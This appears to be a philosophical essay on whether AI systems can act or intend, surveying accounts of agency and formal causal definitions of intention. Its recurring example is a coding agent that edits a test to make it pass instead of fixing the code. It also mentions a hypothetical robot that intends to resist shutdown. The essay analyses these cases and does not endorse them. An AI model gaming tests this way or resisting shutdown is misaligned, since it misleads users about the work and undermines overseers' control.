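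His scale allows for degrees, but this middle step measures the wrong thing. Keeping track of other agents' goals is a social skill, and a solitary animal could act without it. A coding agent might be good at guessing what a programmer was trying to do and still have no goals of its own. Longin mentions animal agency as another possible middle step, which would be more relevant.

Other accounts replace the scale with a profile, so that one system can be more of an agent than another in some respects and less of one in others. Dung uses five dimensions:

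- Goal-directedness is minimal if a system seeks a state in many situations and tries to keep it when disturbed. It is high if the system also chooses between actions by calculating the value of their outcomes.
- Autonomy is minimal if a system can start behaving without someone deliberately activating it. It is high if the system also relies more on learning than on what its designer built in, and can develop new goals.
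- Efficacy is absent if a person has to carry out whatever the system suggests, low if the system controls an environment under supervision, and high if it acts on the physical world without help.
- Planning requires a learned sensitivity to the usefulness of one step for a later one, and increases with the length of the plans.
- Intentionality is the ability to act for reasons, on Dung's demanding conditions of having beliefs and being able to reflect on one's reasons.

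Dung treats goal-directedness as the foundation of the other dimensions of agency. A robot that chose its movements at random might start moving by itself and knock things over, but its behaviour would serve no purpose, so it wouldn't be an agent. Intentional agency, which Dung calls "intentionality" (not in the sense of aboutness), is only one dimension, so a system can be an agent without it. Efficacy also comes in degrees among people. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving their eyes, is an agent on Dung's account but has little efficacy.

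Chai and Railton's working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026) lists seven capacities involved in agency: representing one's surroundings and options, having goals, forming expectations about the value of each option, selecting one, planning and monitoring a series of steps, learning when results differ from expectations, and doing all this more or less independently. It gives a sponge larva as an example of an agent that ranks low on these capacities. The larva has only the beginnings of a nervous system and can't plan, but it swims towards light, avoids immediate threats and finds a suitable place on a reef to attach itself. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room and starts up to check for dust also ranks low. A motion-sensitive light switch has hardly any agency, because it only gives a fixed response to a stimulus.

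Chai and Railton note that people still set most of the goals of current AI agents, whose freedom is mainly in choosing sub-goals and plans. They don't think this disqualifies the systems as agents, though they point out that people and other animals can revise their end goals as well as their sub-goals and plans.

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, written for regulators and developers, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) rate AI systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. The ratings don't require a system to have mental states like those of people. They give ChatGPT-3.5, which could only hold a conversation, 2 for autonomy, 2 for efficacy, 3 for goal complexity and 3 for generality. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, scores 3, 3, 4 and 3 when it has tools for operating a computer. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel emphasise that these scores describe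 a model in a particular setting and can change when someone gives the same model new tools.

These four dimensions make sense for regulation, since a system that can do many kinds of work can cause many kinds of trouble, but they are less suitable as an account of action. Generality has little to do with whether something acts, since a spider acts even though it can do very few things. Goal complexity is also a strange measure, because a system reaches the top level only if it can, among other things, interpret underspecified objectives, and even "make the failing tests pass" is underspecified. The edited test suggests that a system may have to interpret such objectives all the time, and may do it badly.

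### Three systems on Dung's dimensions

Dung's account is the most useful for comparing very different systems because it defines the lowest level of each dimension. The table applies it to a thermostat, a chat model without tools, and the coding agent. Dung discusses chat models but not the other two.

| Dimension | Thermostat | Chat model without tools | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Minimal at most. It restores a set temperature after a disturbance, but we can predict this just as well from its design. | Minimal. We can predict its output by ascribing to it the goal of predicting text accurately. | At least minimal. It tries other ways to a clean report when one fails. Whether it compares the value of outcomes needs testing. |
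| Autonomy | Minimal. It turns on the heating without anyone asking, but learns nothing. | None. It has learned a great deal in training but waits for a prompt. | Minimal once it is running. It needs a request to start, then takes many steps without another. |
| Efficacy | High by the definition. It heats a real room without help. | None. It produces text, and a person has to act on it. | Low. It changes files itself, but in a virtual environment and usually under supervision. |
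| Planning | None. Its designer built in the link between heating and temperature. | Minimal at most. Training with rewards can teach it that one step helps a later one, but it may carry nothing from one conversation to the next. | More than minimal. It opens a file because it will need to change it later. |
| Intentionality | None. It can't combine its reading with different goals or consider a reason. | Uncertain. It can discuss reasons, but this doesn't establish that it has beliefs. | Uncertain. It can state and revise a reason, but that reason may not have produced the edit. |

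Dung says that one system has more agency than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. If the two uncertain entries are equal, the coding agent has more agency than the chat model. But it doesn't have more agency than the thermostat, which scores higher on efficacy, and this result is hard to accept. Dung could avoid it by denying that the thermostat has any goals, which would give it a score of zero on every dimension. But his test for a minimal goal is whether ascribing it is useful. An engineer who knows how the thermostat works gains nothing by ascribing a goal to it, while a guest who wants a warmer room might. The comparison then depends on who is making the prediction, although Dung thinks that minimal goals are objective patterns.

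Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy ratings have a similar problem. The ratings combine the size of a system's effects with the kind of environment it works in, and a system with minor effects in a physical environment gets a 3. A thermostat would therefore get the same rating as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the ratings as rough guides that need refinement.

Accounts that use the same words can also classify the same system differently. The thermostat fails Floridi's test of autonomy because it needs a change in temperature to act, but passes Dung's because it doesn't need a person. Dung denies that a chat model has any efficacy, whereas Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give ChatGPT-3.5 an efficacy score of 2 because its answers influence what people do. A claim that one system is "more autonomous" than another means little unless the writer specifies the scale.

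Some of Dung's remarks about language models date from before coding agents came into wide use. He wrote that ChatGPT starts acting only when prompted, that such models are mere tools in a sense he wanted to make more precise, and that they can't change the world themselves because they only produce text. He excluded augmented models from the last remark, and a coding agent is an augmented model. The remark about prompts is still true of many agents, but it matters less now. A person could intervene after every answer when a model gave one answer per prompt, but a single request to a coding agent can start a long series of commands that nobody reads until the end.

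The table's most uncertain entries matter most to the standard theory. A researcher could test whether the coding agent chooses by the value of outcomes by adapting outcome devaluation, a method from animal psychology that Dung mentions. Researchers train a rat to press a lever for food and then make the food unpleasant. If the rat presses less before it could have learned that pressing now brings unpleasant food, it was pressing for the food and not out of habit. A researcher could similarly tell the coding agent that a clean report no longer has any value and see whether it still edits the test.

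### Explaining an action and describing a system

Wong distinguishes two problems that these accounts often conflate. The problem of action is to say when behaviour is something a system does rather than something that happens to it. The problem of agenthood is to say whether the system can act at all. Philosophers have mostly worked on the problem of action, because nobody seriously doubts that healthy adults are agents. Wong thinks that for AI we have to address agenthood first, because a system's behaviour can be action only if the system can act. But he also says that we need some idea of which behaviour would count as action before we can decide whether something is an agent.

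Dung's profile covers only agenthood. A coding agent has the same profile when it wipes the test files by crashing as it had when it changed the 12 to an 11, so we can't use the profile to distinguish the edit, which was an action, from the crash, which wasn't. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's ratings and Floridi's criteria have the same limitation. These accounts therefore can't replace a theory of action, though this isn't a fault in a tool for comparing systems or deciding how closely to supervise them.

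One could extend these accounts to cover action by adding that an action is an event that comes from exercising the capacities in the profile. Chai and Railton's account is the easiest to extend because the capacities it describes work together. The coding agent represents the failing test, expects that changing the number will produce a clean report, selects that option and checks the result. The crash involves none of this. Chai and Railton similarly contrast the sponge larva with a grain of sand that a current carries along the same path.

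However, the extension requires a representation of the situation, a goal, an expectation about what will serve it and a selection between options, which together are very close to the standard theory's belief, desire and intention. If those capacities explain why the edit was an action, the edit may have been intentional, and the extension is a version of the reply that machines can meet the existing conditions. If the capacities are too simple to count as beliefs and desires, the extension is an alternative to the standard theory, but its supporters have to explain why such simple capacities are enough for action. Frankfurt's account avoids this problem because it distinguishes the walking spider from the one on strings without attributing an expectation to either.

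Dung's account also doesn't support the claim that machines act, because he assumes from the start that artificial agency is conceptually possible. He justifies this assumption by its usefulness, since an account that excluded all machines couldn't describe the differences between them. That is a good reason to use the account to compare machines, but it won't persuade someone who thinks that machines differ from one another only as tools do.

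Wong compares two ways of deciding whether a system is an agent. An architectural approach identifies what makes action possible inside clear cases of agents, then looks for the same thing in other systems. Anscombe's theory, Burge's and the enactivists' are all architectural, although they disagree about whether the important feature is reason, central control or life. This approach risks chauvinism, because there may be ways of being an agent that the familiar cases don't reveal. A behavioural approach considers only what a system does, as a biologist might when observing a new species. The risk is that people will see agents where there are none. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed that people readily attribute agency even to moving geometric shapes.

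Wong concludes that we need both approaches. He thinks that if a system behaved exactly like an agent, but we found nothing inside it that could plausibly support agency, we would stop regarding it as an agent. This is plausible for Block's machine, which looks up its replies in a list, but it leaves open what would count as plausible support in an unfamiliar system.

His discussion of ChatGPT relies on evidence from 2024 and earlier. In one experiment he cites, people judged GPT-4 to be human in 54% of conversations and real people to be human in 67%. He says researchers still have doubts partly because the model did poorly on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles, and partly because we don't understand how its architecture produces its abilities. The puzzles no longer support those doubts, since Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the first version of the test (ARC Prize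 Foundation, "Claude Opus 5", July 2026). His point about architecture doesn't depend on test scores. A high score may even make it more pressing, because sceptics then have less to object to in the system's behaviour.

### Whether agency is a natural kind

These accounts might disagree because there is no single thing for them to describe. In a post on the forum LessWrong, SJ argues that agency is a useful construct rather than a natural kind (a category that reflects how the world is and not just our interests). On this view, "agency" summarises facts about how a system maintains its boundaries, models itself, processes information and makes decisions. The summary works well for people, who resemble each other in these respects, but it may mislead us about AI systems, which can have some of these features without the others.

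SJ compares this with Derek Parfit's view of personal identity, which holds that once we know all the facts about a person's body and mind over time, there is no further fact about whether they are still the same person. Similarly, once we know what the coding agent represented, whether it would have corrected a failed edit and how training had shaped it, there may be no further fact about whether it acted. The argument over the edit would then be partly about how to use the word "act".

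A commenter on the post asked which notion of a natural kind SJ had in mind. On a view associated with W. V. Quine, a category that does useful work in science is a natural kind in the only sense that matters, and agency may be as legitimate as many concepts in biology. SJ replied that a natural kind should have a clear boundary or be a clear property that things have to some degree, but conceded that our interests partly determine which boundaries we find clear. That concession weakens the contrast between constructs and natural kinds. Another commenter argued that evolution and reinforcement learning both tend to produce goal-directed systems, which would explain why the concept of agency is widely useful even if its boundaries are vague.

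Wong mentions the same doubt in a footnote and answers that psychology and neuroscience already study agency successfully. Chai and Railton claim more specifically that their seven capacities form a "functional kind" because together they allow a system to pursue a goal over time. This could be true even if no sharp line divides agents from other things. Researchers could also test it, because capacities that belong together should depend on each other. If a model could plan well but never learned from a failed plan, for example, that would be some evidence that the seven capacities are just separate abilities.

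SJ's argument also does more damage to claims about which systems are agents than to claims about which events are actions. There may be no fact about whether a thermostat is an agent, just as there may be no fact about how many grains make a heap. But a spider walking differs from a spider that a boy moves with strings, wherever we draw the line between agents and other systems. An edit that the software would have retried if it had failed likewise differs from a crash that happened to wipe the same file.

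## Accounts that place action in people and machines together

The edit to the test might belong to the user and the coding agent together, perhaps along with the developer who trained the model and whoever let the software change test files. On this idea, called distributed agency, an action can belong to a group of people and machines without belonging to any single member. Johnson and Verdicchio described the Volkswagen fraud in a similar way but attributed intentions only to the people. Other writers go further and treat people and machines alike.

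### The person with the gun

The best-known theory of this kind is actor-network theory, which sociologists of science began to develop in the 1980s. Bruno Latour, one of its founders, wrote in *On Technical Mediation* (1994) that he wanted to "give activity back to objects". His chapter *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans* applies the theory to a shooting.

Latour thinks that both sides of the gun control debate go wrong by starting with a person and a thing whose natures are already fixed. Campaigners for gun control say that guns kill people, meaning that a gun can turn a good citizen into a killer. The National Rifle Association replies that people kill people, and that a gun only makes a person more efficient at what they would have done anyway.

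In Latour's version, an angry person wants revenge, isn't strong enough to take it, and picks up a gun. The person and the gun now form a new agent, whose goal isn't settled in advance. This agent may keep the person's original goal, in which case the gun is just a tool, or it may adopt the purpose built into the gun. More often, Latour thinks, a goal emerges that matches neither. For example, someone who only wanted to hurt an enemy now wants to kill them. Latour calls this change "translation". The gun changes too, for example from sports equipment to a weapon.

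Latour calls anything that plays a part in an action, human or not, an "actant", and he holds that the action belongs to all the associated actants together. Flying takes planes, airports and ticket counters, so he says that B-52s don't fly but the US Air Force does. He concludes that the actants in a shooting must also share responsibility for it.

People rarely notice how many actants are involved in an action until something breaks. A lecturer treats an overhead projector as one thing, or hardly notices it, until it fails and repairers examine the lens and the bulb. Similarly, a user who sees a report with no errors may think of the coding agent as a single helper. If the program then fails, an investigator will find a model, the software that runs it, the rewards used in training, a permission to change test files and a loosely worded request.

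Translation seems to describe the edited test well, since the user wanted working code and enlisted a coding agent, and together they produced a clean report. The two cases differ in what the person wants, however. The gunman comes to want to kill, so a defender of the standard theory can say that holding the gun changed his desires and that he acted on them. The user never wanted a clean report on faulty code. Either the software had that goal or nothing did, and calling the pair a new agent doesn't settle which.

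### Striano's case against intention

Striano wants a theory of action under which any artificial entity can act. He objects that the standard conception doesn't make clear what mental states are or how they cause actions. He finds it no clearer to say, as some critics of that conception do, that agency can be spontaneous or can show a will without depending on mental states.

These are weak grounds for rejecting the standard conception. Davidson admitted that he couldn't fully explain how reasons must cause an action, and most of his followers took this as a problem to work on. Striano also says we need a different conception to justify the existence of artificial agents, but this won't persuade anyone who doubts that such agents exist. His case therefore depends on whether his alternative is better.

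Striano takes part of his account from new materialism, a movement in philosophy and social theory that regards matter as active and self-organising. Jane Bennett, one of its main writers, describes agency as distributed between human and nonhuman elements. Karen Barad coined the word "intra-action" for causal relations through which things first become distinct from each other. On this view, agency is something that happens, rather than something an individual has. Striano likes the view because it separates acting from thinking, and so can explain why an AI system does something unexpected without assuming that the system is conscious.

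However, Striano thinks that new materialism neglects the parts of a system. An assembly line makes a worker move at its pace, and a computer game trains a player's reactions and posture. In both cases one component conditions another in a definite direction, and we have to be able to describe that influence if we want to change it. If we can say only that agency happened, the results of technology become events that nobody can control, an outcome Striano calls techno-fatalism. He therefore uses intra-action to explain changes in a whole system, and adds ordinary interaction to explain what its parts do to each other.

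### Feedback and reflexive machines

Striano connects the two levels through feedback, a concept from cybernetics, the study of control and self-regulation in living things and machines, which Norbert Wiener founded in the 1940s. Feedback occurs when the result of what a system does returns to it and corrects, changes or reinforces what it does next. Wiener's examples included the thermostat and the governor of a steam engine. Striano thinks control runs both ways between people and machines. A screen trains its user to supply the inputs the machine needs, and also lets the user correct the machine.

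Striano then distinguishes automatic from reflexive systems. An automatic system follows a program that something else has given it, while a reflexive system can change its behaviour based on its earlier results. He takes the term "reflexive" from the philosopher Yuk Hui and uses it instead of "autonomous" to avoid implying that such systems have a will. People, animals and plants also do a great deal automatically, so the distinction doesn't separate living things from machines. His example of a highly reflexive machine is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and other board games by playing against itself.

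Striano suggests that reflexive machines have an inner purpose, which for AI systems is "algorithmic thinking". By this he means solving a problem in a finite number of steps and adjusting the strategy according to the results. But this describes how a system pursues a goal without specifying the goal. A coding agent that repairs the function and one that edits the test both work this way, so their inner purpose can't explain the difference between them.

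The remaining ideas come from the social psychologist George Herbert Mead and the philosopher Gilbert Simondon. Mead treated the stimulus as part of the act, and his theory covers both immediate reactions and delayed responses that involve selection. Simondon contributed the idea of a metastable equilibrium, a balance that holds for now but retains enough tension for the system to change. Striano defines an action as "purposeful behaviour aimed at solving compatibility problems and establishing metastable equilibria through information transmission".

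### What the definition excludes

The edited test fits this definition. The function and the test are incompatible, and a test report gives the model this information. The model writes a command that edits the test, and the next report shows no failures. The balance lasts until someone changes the code again.

Repairing the function would have solved the same problem, though, and the definition doesn't specify which compatibility matters. The coding agent restored the balance by editing the test so that it no longer alerted the programmer to a fault. If the system includes the programmer, this edit made things worse. Striano could still call it an action, since his definition requires only that the behaviour be aimed at a solution.

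A thermostat also fits Striano's account. If the room is at 17 degrees and the setting is 20, the sensor transmits the difference and the heating comes on. An ordinary thermostat never changes its own rule, so its action is presumably automatic, whereas the action of one that learned to start earlier on cold mornings would be reflexive. Both still act, because Striano counts the immediate responses of mechanical systems as acts. He would welcome the thermostat's inclusion, since he says in a footnote that he wants to guarantee agency to any artificial entity.

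Under this definition, the batter's ball doesn't act when it breaks the window, because it has no purpose and receives no information. The definition also excludes a crash that wipes the test files, because the crash isn't aimed at solving anything. This is an improvement on Schreiber's theory, which had no test to exclude the ball.

The human body is a harder case for the definition. Frankfurt denied that the widening of a pupil is something a person does, but it fits the definition because signals from the eye correct a mismatch with the light. Striano could attribute the widening to the eye instead, but then almost every regulated process in a body or an office building would count as an action, and we would need another theory to identify which are the person's.

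### Shared responsibility and the Dutch benefits scandal

Striano distinguishes responsibility from accountability. Responsibility, as he uses the word, is a duty to do certain things, and several people can share it. Accountability is an obligation for an outcome, even when someone else did the work. It requires foresight of the consequences, and people can't share it.

Striano takes his conditions for accountability from T. S. Goetze. A person must have been able to control whether the event occurred, and must have known, or be at fault for not knowing, that it could result from what they did. Striano thinks no human meets these conditions for what an autonomous artificial agent does. This is a version of the responsibility gap, but he concludes that people have more responsibility as a result. Because designers can't foresee everything, they must plan for failure and leave ways for people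 to correct the system. With a coding agent, the developer and the user might share duties such as restricting which files it can change and reading its edits.

His example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. He reports that the tax authority falsely accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, and that it based the accusations on the decision of an algorithm called SyRI. Official sources suggest that the software was a different one. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) describes SyRI as a system that linked data from public bodies and produced "risk reports" on people who seemed worth investigating. The Minister of Social Affairs and Employment ran it at the request of groups of public bodies. The court listed five projects since 2015, most of them in particular neighbourhoods of cities such as Rotterdam and Haarlem, and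 none named for childcare benefit.

Striano seems to have named the wrong system in citing SyRI, because the Dutch data protection regulator's findings on childcare benefit concern the tax authority's own risk system. According to the GDPR Enforcement Tracker, a database of fines, the regulator fined the finance minister €2.75 million because tax offices had processed data on applicants' dual nationality, partly to classify them automatically. Clifford Chance's *Dutch government fraud scandal leads to record breaking GDPR fine* (2022) describes the software as a self-learning algorithm that created risk profiles. EDPB's *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’* (2022) summarises a separate decision on the tax authority's blacklist of suspected fraud. Some connection to SyRI is possible, since the tax authority was one of the bodies that could request it.

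The mistake matters because Goetze uses the case to argue that nobody who developed, implemented or trained the algorithm was individually guilty. The regulator found that the tax authority should have deleted the nationality data by January 2014, but it still held such data in May 2018. Officials could control whether they kept the data and used it to classify people, and they should have known that this could lead to discrimination, even if they couldn't predict which families the software would pick out. So it looks as if someone could meet his conditions.

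Striano's advice to leave room for correction suits SyRI better. The court found that SyRI's use was not transparent and verifiable enough, and the authorities told people about risk reports on them only if they asked.

### Joint action with an unequal partner

Philosophers usually explain joint action, such as two people carrying a sofa upstairs, by what each person intends. Michael Bratman requires both partners to intend the shared end, so someone forced at gunpoint to help a chef make a sauce isn't collaborating. In *The AI-Stance*, Strasser and Wilby doubt that any existing artificial system can intend an end, but they think some machines can still be partners in a minimal kind of joint action.

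Strasser and Wilby argue against Davidson that infants and some other animals appear to act jointly without the network of beliefs he thinks intentions require. If a creature had to have either the whole network or no intentions at all, children would have to acquire it in one jump, and so would our evolutionary ancestors. They also argue, against Searle's view that mental states are biological phenomena, that biology may be just one way of realising agency. Infants are good evidence for something between full intention and mere behaviour, but they don't show that machines also fall in between. Strasser and Wilby treat this as the default once they have rejected Davidson and Searle, whereas a sceptic would ask for positive evidence.

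Anna Strasser argued in *From tools to social agents* (2020) that the partners in a joint action need not meet the same conditions. The person has full intentions, while the machine needs only minimal abilities to act and coordinate. Strasser and Schwitzgebel, in *Quasi-Sociality*, apply this idea to language models and suggest that some interactions with AI may be neither mere tool use nor proper social interaction.

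Strasser and Wilby propose that we take an "AI-stance" towards such partners, treating the machine as fully rational about means but unable to evaluate or reconsider ends. They think Dennett's intentional stance attributes too much to the machine, which works only within the domain it was designed for, and that the design stance attributes too little. The restriction to one domain is harder to defend for a general language model than for a chess program. The AI-stance is also risky for the user of a coding agent, because someone who assumes that machines contribute only means won't check whether the agent substituted an end of its own when it edited the test.

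Joint action helps explain the choice of the early flight, which the accordion effect left unexplained. If the user supplies the goal and the software supplies the means, we can explain that choice by what the software contributed.

Partners in a joint project sometimes act alone. Suppose two people agree to repair a fence, and one of them secretly paints over the rotten boards instead of replacing them. They worked on the fence together, but only one of them covered up the rot. Similarly, the user and the coding agent may have worked on the program together although only the agent edited the test. If so, we still have to ask whether the software can act by itself.

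### Systems with a living member

Tomczyk argues that a person and a device can form a single agent that meets the enactivists' conditions of minimal agency. She starts from the extended mind, which Andy Clark and David Chalmers introduced in 1998. If processes in a person's body and in a device continuously affect each other, the person and the device form one cognitive system. A person navigating with a device that turns images into sounds might be an example.

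Tomczyk thinks that a system made up of a person and a device can be an agent even though only the person is alive. The person sets the system's boundaries by taking up the device, starts the system's activity and gives it something of value to achieve. Intention and responsibility remain with the person, but the agent is the whole system because the processes that carry out the task run through both the person and the device.

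Tomczyk makes a similar case for groups. John Mingers objects that a self-producing system makes its own components, whereas a group doesn't make its members, who can leave it or belong to several groups at once. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann avoided this problem by treating groups as made of communications, each of which gives rise to more. Mingers replies that Luhmann didn't explain how communications arise from people. Tomczyk admits that these problems remain but still accepts group agents, partly because of Dave Elder-Vass's work on how groups affect their members. For example, a queue makes people wait their turn, which no one in it could make the others do alone.

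Boundaries are also a difficulty for her view of devices. When a cat moves her newborn kitten closer to keep it warm, the kitten's movement isn't its own action, because the mother causes it. Fred Cummins pointed out that if we treat the cat family as one system, the source of the movement is inside that system. Tomczyk accepts that observers can draw the boundaries differently for different purposes. This makes it easy to count the user and the coding agent as one agent, but perhaps too easy, since we could describe many things that happen to a part as actions of a larger whole.

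Even with that boundary, the edit may not be the larger system's action. A user who has gone to lunch isn't in continuous exchange with the software, so there may be no extended system. If the user stays and works alongside it, the system's values come from the user, who wants working code. The edit comes from inside the system but conflicts with those values, rather like a Parkinson's tremor. Tomczyk concedes that it is hard to tell a failed attempt from a malfunction, so she could also call the edit a clumsy attempt to give the user what they wanted.

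### Whether everything acts

If agency is attributed too widely, the word no longer distinguishes actions from other events. *Theory and Description*, an account of actor-network theory, holds that artefacts, like people, become agents when they exist in a form that makes a difference to what others do. By that standard, the batter's ball is an agent because the householder has to replace the window. A sleeper's arm that goes up and wakes somebody is an agent too, so the criterion can't distinguish raising an arm from the arm's going up. The same problem arises if we attribute the edit to everything that contributed to it. The list would include the user, the model, its training and the file permissions, but so would the list for a crash that wiped the same file.

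One reply is that Latour's theory is more modest than it seems. According to the editors who introduce one of his essays, it holds that the material world limits what people can do, not that machines think or decide as people do. Their example is that nobody can simply tell a car engine to do a hundred miles per gallon. Davidson could agree with this, but only because on this reading "actant" means little more than a thing that influences the result.

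Latour has a better answer, which is to begin with the association and then find out what each member contributed. He says that he can't start from fully formed human subjects and objects, but that they may be his "point of arrival". He also distinguishes mediators from intermediaries. A course page on FutureLearn explains that an intermediary is neutral, while a mediator actively contributes to how someone achieves an end. The cable that carries the user's request is an intermediary, and the model that turns the request into an altered number is a mediator. This distinction is useful, and Davidson's principle that agents cause whatever their actions cause doesn't capture it. But a gust of wind that blows the ball into the window also changes the result, so a thing can be a mediator without acting in the sense that matters here.

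Other accounts keep the contrast between people and machines by giving them different kinds of agency. In *Machine Agency in Human-Machine Networks; Impacts and Trust Implications*, Engen, Pickering and Walland (2016) report that Rose and colleagues grant agency to both but reserve self-awareness, social awareness and intentionality for people. Engen et al. define agency as the capacity to perform activities in line with a set of goals, which excludes an object such as a ball. They also allow agency to vary by degree, so a sensor with one fixed task has little, while a program that posts on social media as if it were a person has more. However, they suggest understanding machine agency partly through the designers' intentions, which helps least when a program makes an edit that no designer wanted.

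Distributed accounts are most useful for preventing the next edit. A company could reword the request, try another model or make the test files read-only, changing one thing at a time. If only the read-only setting stops the edits, the company has found the contribution it can most easily change, but nobody would say the old file permissions edited the test.

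## Formal definitions of intention and agency

A company can find out what stops a coding agent from editing test files by making the files read-only, and a similar experiment can help to find out why the agent edits them. If the agent leaves the tests alone when it will get a clean report either way, it was probably editing them to get a clean report. Computer scientists have turned this idea into definitions of intention and agency that are precise enough to compute. The definitions don't require consciousness, language or a living body, so if they are right, a system could have intentions without having a human psychology.

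### Guaranteeing the outcome

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) defines the intention with which an agent acts. Informally, an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would be just as good for it, provided that the other action was also guaranteed to cause the outcome. In the paper's example, Alice's watering makes her plants grow. She intends this outcome, because she would no longer want to water the plants if they were sure to grow anyway.

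Suppose the coding agent assigns a clean report a utility of 10, editing the test lowers its utility by 1, and its only alternative is to do nothing. Editing yields 10 − 1 = 9 and doing nothing yields 0, so it edits the test. If a clean report were guaranteed whatever the agent did, doing nothing would yield 10, which is more than 9, so the agent intends the clean report.

The edit also reduces test coverage, because the tests no longer check the faulty function properly. Suppose the agent does not value coverage. If we guarantee only the loss of coverage, doing nothing still yields 0, which is less than 9. The loss is therefore a side effect, even if the agent knew about it.

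The same calculation shows what the agent intends as a means. If we guarantee that the test file contains 11, the report will be clean anyway, so doing nothing yields 10. The agent therefore intends to change the number as well as to get the clean report. Ward and colleagues describe a coffee-fetching robot that has to get beans, run the espresso machine and resist being switched off. It intends all three, because it could skip any step that was sure to happen anyway.

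The definition matches what lawyers would call direct intent. It excludes the almost certain side effects of what someone directly intends, which indirect intent also includes. For example, the man paid to pump poisoned water does not intend the household's deaths, because he would keep pumping for the pay even if they were sure to die anyway. This does not determine whether he poisons them intentionally, because Ward and colleagues treat intentional action as a separate notion, as they do intentions for the future.

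This separation matters less for the edited test than it might seem. The standard conception requires the edit to be intentional under some description, and "getting a clean report" is such a description if the agent edits the test with that intention. However, the calculation began by assigning options and values to the software, and someone who doubts that software has intentions may also doubt that it values anything.

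### The formal statement

Ward and colleagues state the definition for a structural causal influence model, which is a diagram of causes and effects with three kinds of variable. Decision variables are what the agent chooses, utility variables are what it values, and chance variables are everything else. A policy π is a rule that determines the agent's choice from what it observes. A setting is one possible outcome of all the outside random factors.

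In simplified notation, an agent that follows π intentionally causes the outcomes *O* in a setting *e* if:

- *O* is part of a set of outcomes *Y*, each outcome in *Y* has a set of settings in which we hold it fixed, and *e* is among those settings for every outcome in *O*;
- the agent could have followed another policy π′ for which EU(π) ≤ EU(π′ | *Y* fixed as under π, in those settings);
- no smaller set of outcomes or settings satisfies this inequality.

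EU is expected utility, the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. The left side of the inequality is the agent's expected utility under its actual policy. The right side is its expected utility under the alternative if the outcomes in *Y* happened just as they do under the actual policy. The inequality is true for the clean report (9 ≤ 10) but false for the loss of coverage (9 ≤ 0). Fixing both outcomes also gives 9 ≤ 10, but the report is enough by itself, so the last condition excludes the loss of coverage.

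The definition uses sets of outcomes because people often act for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. In the example of Larry's trip to the barber, suppose the haircut is worth 5 to him, the cream soda is worth 1 and the trip costs 3, so going yields 3. If the haircut were guaranteed, staying at home would yield 5, which is more than going, so he intends to get the haircut. If only the soda were guaranteed, staying would yield 1 and he would still go, so getting the soda is a side effect of his trip.

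Now suppose the soda is also worth 5. Going yields 7, and staying yields 5 if we guarantee either the haircut or the soda. Staying becomes the better choice only if we guarantee both, which makes it worth 10, so by the definition Larry intends to get both. Davidson would disagree if the wish for a soda, however strong, had played no part in causing him to go. The definition does not allow for strong reasons that have no effect on the choice. This is a problem when the definition is applied to people, who can want something very much without acting on that desire, but not when it is applied to a system that adds up the value of every outcome before it chooses, because everything such a system values affects the total.

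The settings are meant to exclude luck. Ward and colleagues imagine a recommendation program that gets a reward when a user watches what it suggests. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, and the program still gets the reward. Under their definition, the program intends the user to watch in the other cases but not in this one, because no recommendation could have made a difference. An earlier definition by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner gives the opposite result if the sleeping user is the best possible outcome for the program. Ward and colleagues prove that under their definition, an agent's decision is always a cause of what it intentionally brings about, at least in the agent's model of the world.

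The result also depends on which alternatives we compare. Suppose the coding agent could also repair the function, which would take 4 units of effort and have a net value of 6. If we ask why the agent edited the test instead of doing nothing, it did so to get a clean report. If we ask why it edited the test instead of repairing the function, it did so to save effort, because repairing would still be worth only 6 if a clean report were guaranteed, but would be worth 9, as much as editing, if it were guaranteed to take only 1 unit of effort. People's reasons often depend on the alternatives too, so this isn't a fault in the definition, but anyone who reports an agent's intention should say what the alternatives were.

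### Inferring intention from behaviour

An investigator usually can't directly observe what a real system values or what it believes about cause and effect. Ward and colleagues therefore give a behavioural version of the definition, which tests whether the agent acts differently when the outcome is guaranteed. They represent an adaptive agent as a function Γ, which takes a description of a situation *M* and gives the policy the agent would follow in it. *M*\* is the same situation with the outcome guaranteed, and the agent behaviourally intends the outcome if Γ(*M*) ≠ Γ(*M*\*), again using the smallest sets of outcomes and settings that make a difference.

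The two versions agree if the agent is robustly optimal, meaning it finds the best policy in every altered situation, and if it changes its policy only to gain utility. No real system is likely to meet the first condition fully. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the behavioural version may ascribe intent to a very broad range of systems, and say it is better suited to systems that more closely resemble rational agents.

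They apply the behavioural test to CoinRun, a video game in which a character has to get past obstacles to reach a coin. One agent was trained with the coin always at the far right of the level. When researchers later put the coin directly in front of this agent, it still went to the right-hand end. Guaranteeing that it would get the coin didn't change its behaviour, so getting the coin was not, by itself, a sufficient reason for that behaviour. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, no longer went to the end of the level when the coin was close by, so it passed the test for intending to get the coin.

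During the original training, the two goals would have led to the same behaviour because the coin was at the end of the level. The test distinguished between them by changing one fact. Being able to distinguish between goals in this way is also the definition's main advantage for the edited test, because the log of commands is consistent with more than one account of the agent's goal.

However, it can be hard to guarantee exactly one thing. With a language model, the investigator usually has to add words to the request, and these may change more than the outcome. For example, GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive but refused when the user claimed to already know how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make explosives. Ward and colleagues think the added words may instead have made GPT-4 recognise what the instructions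 were for, or changed how it weighed being helpful against being harmless.

### Agents as systems that adapt

The behavioural test assumes that the system is an agent. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose defining agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may block it as well as a purpose-built plug, but the rock would not change if the pipe were wider.

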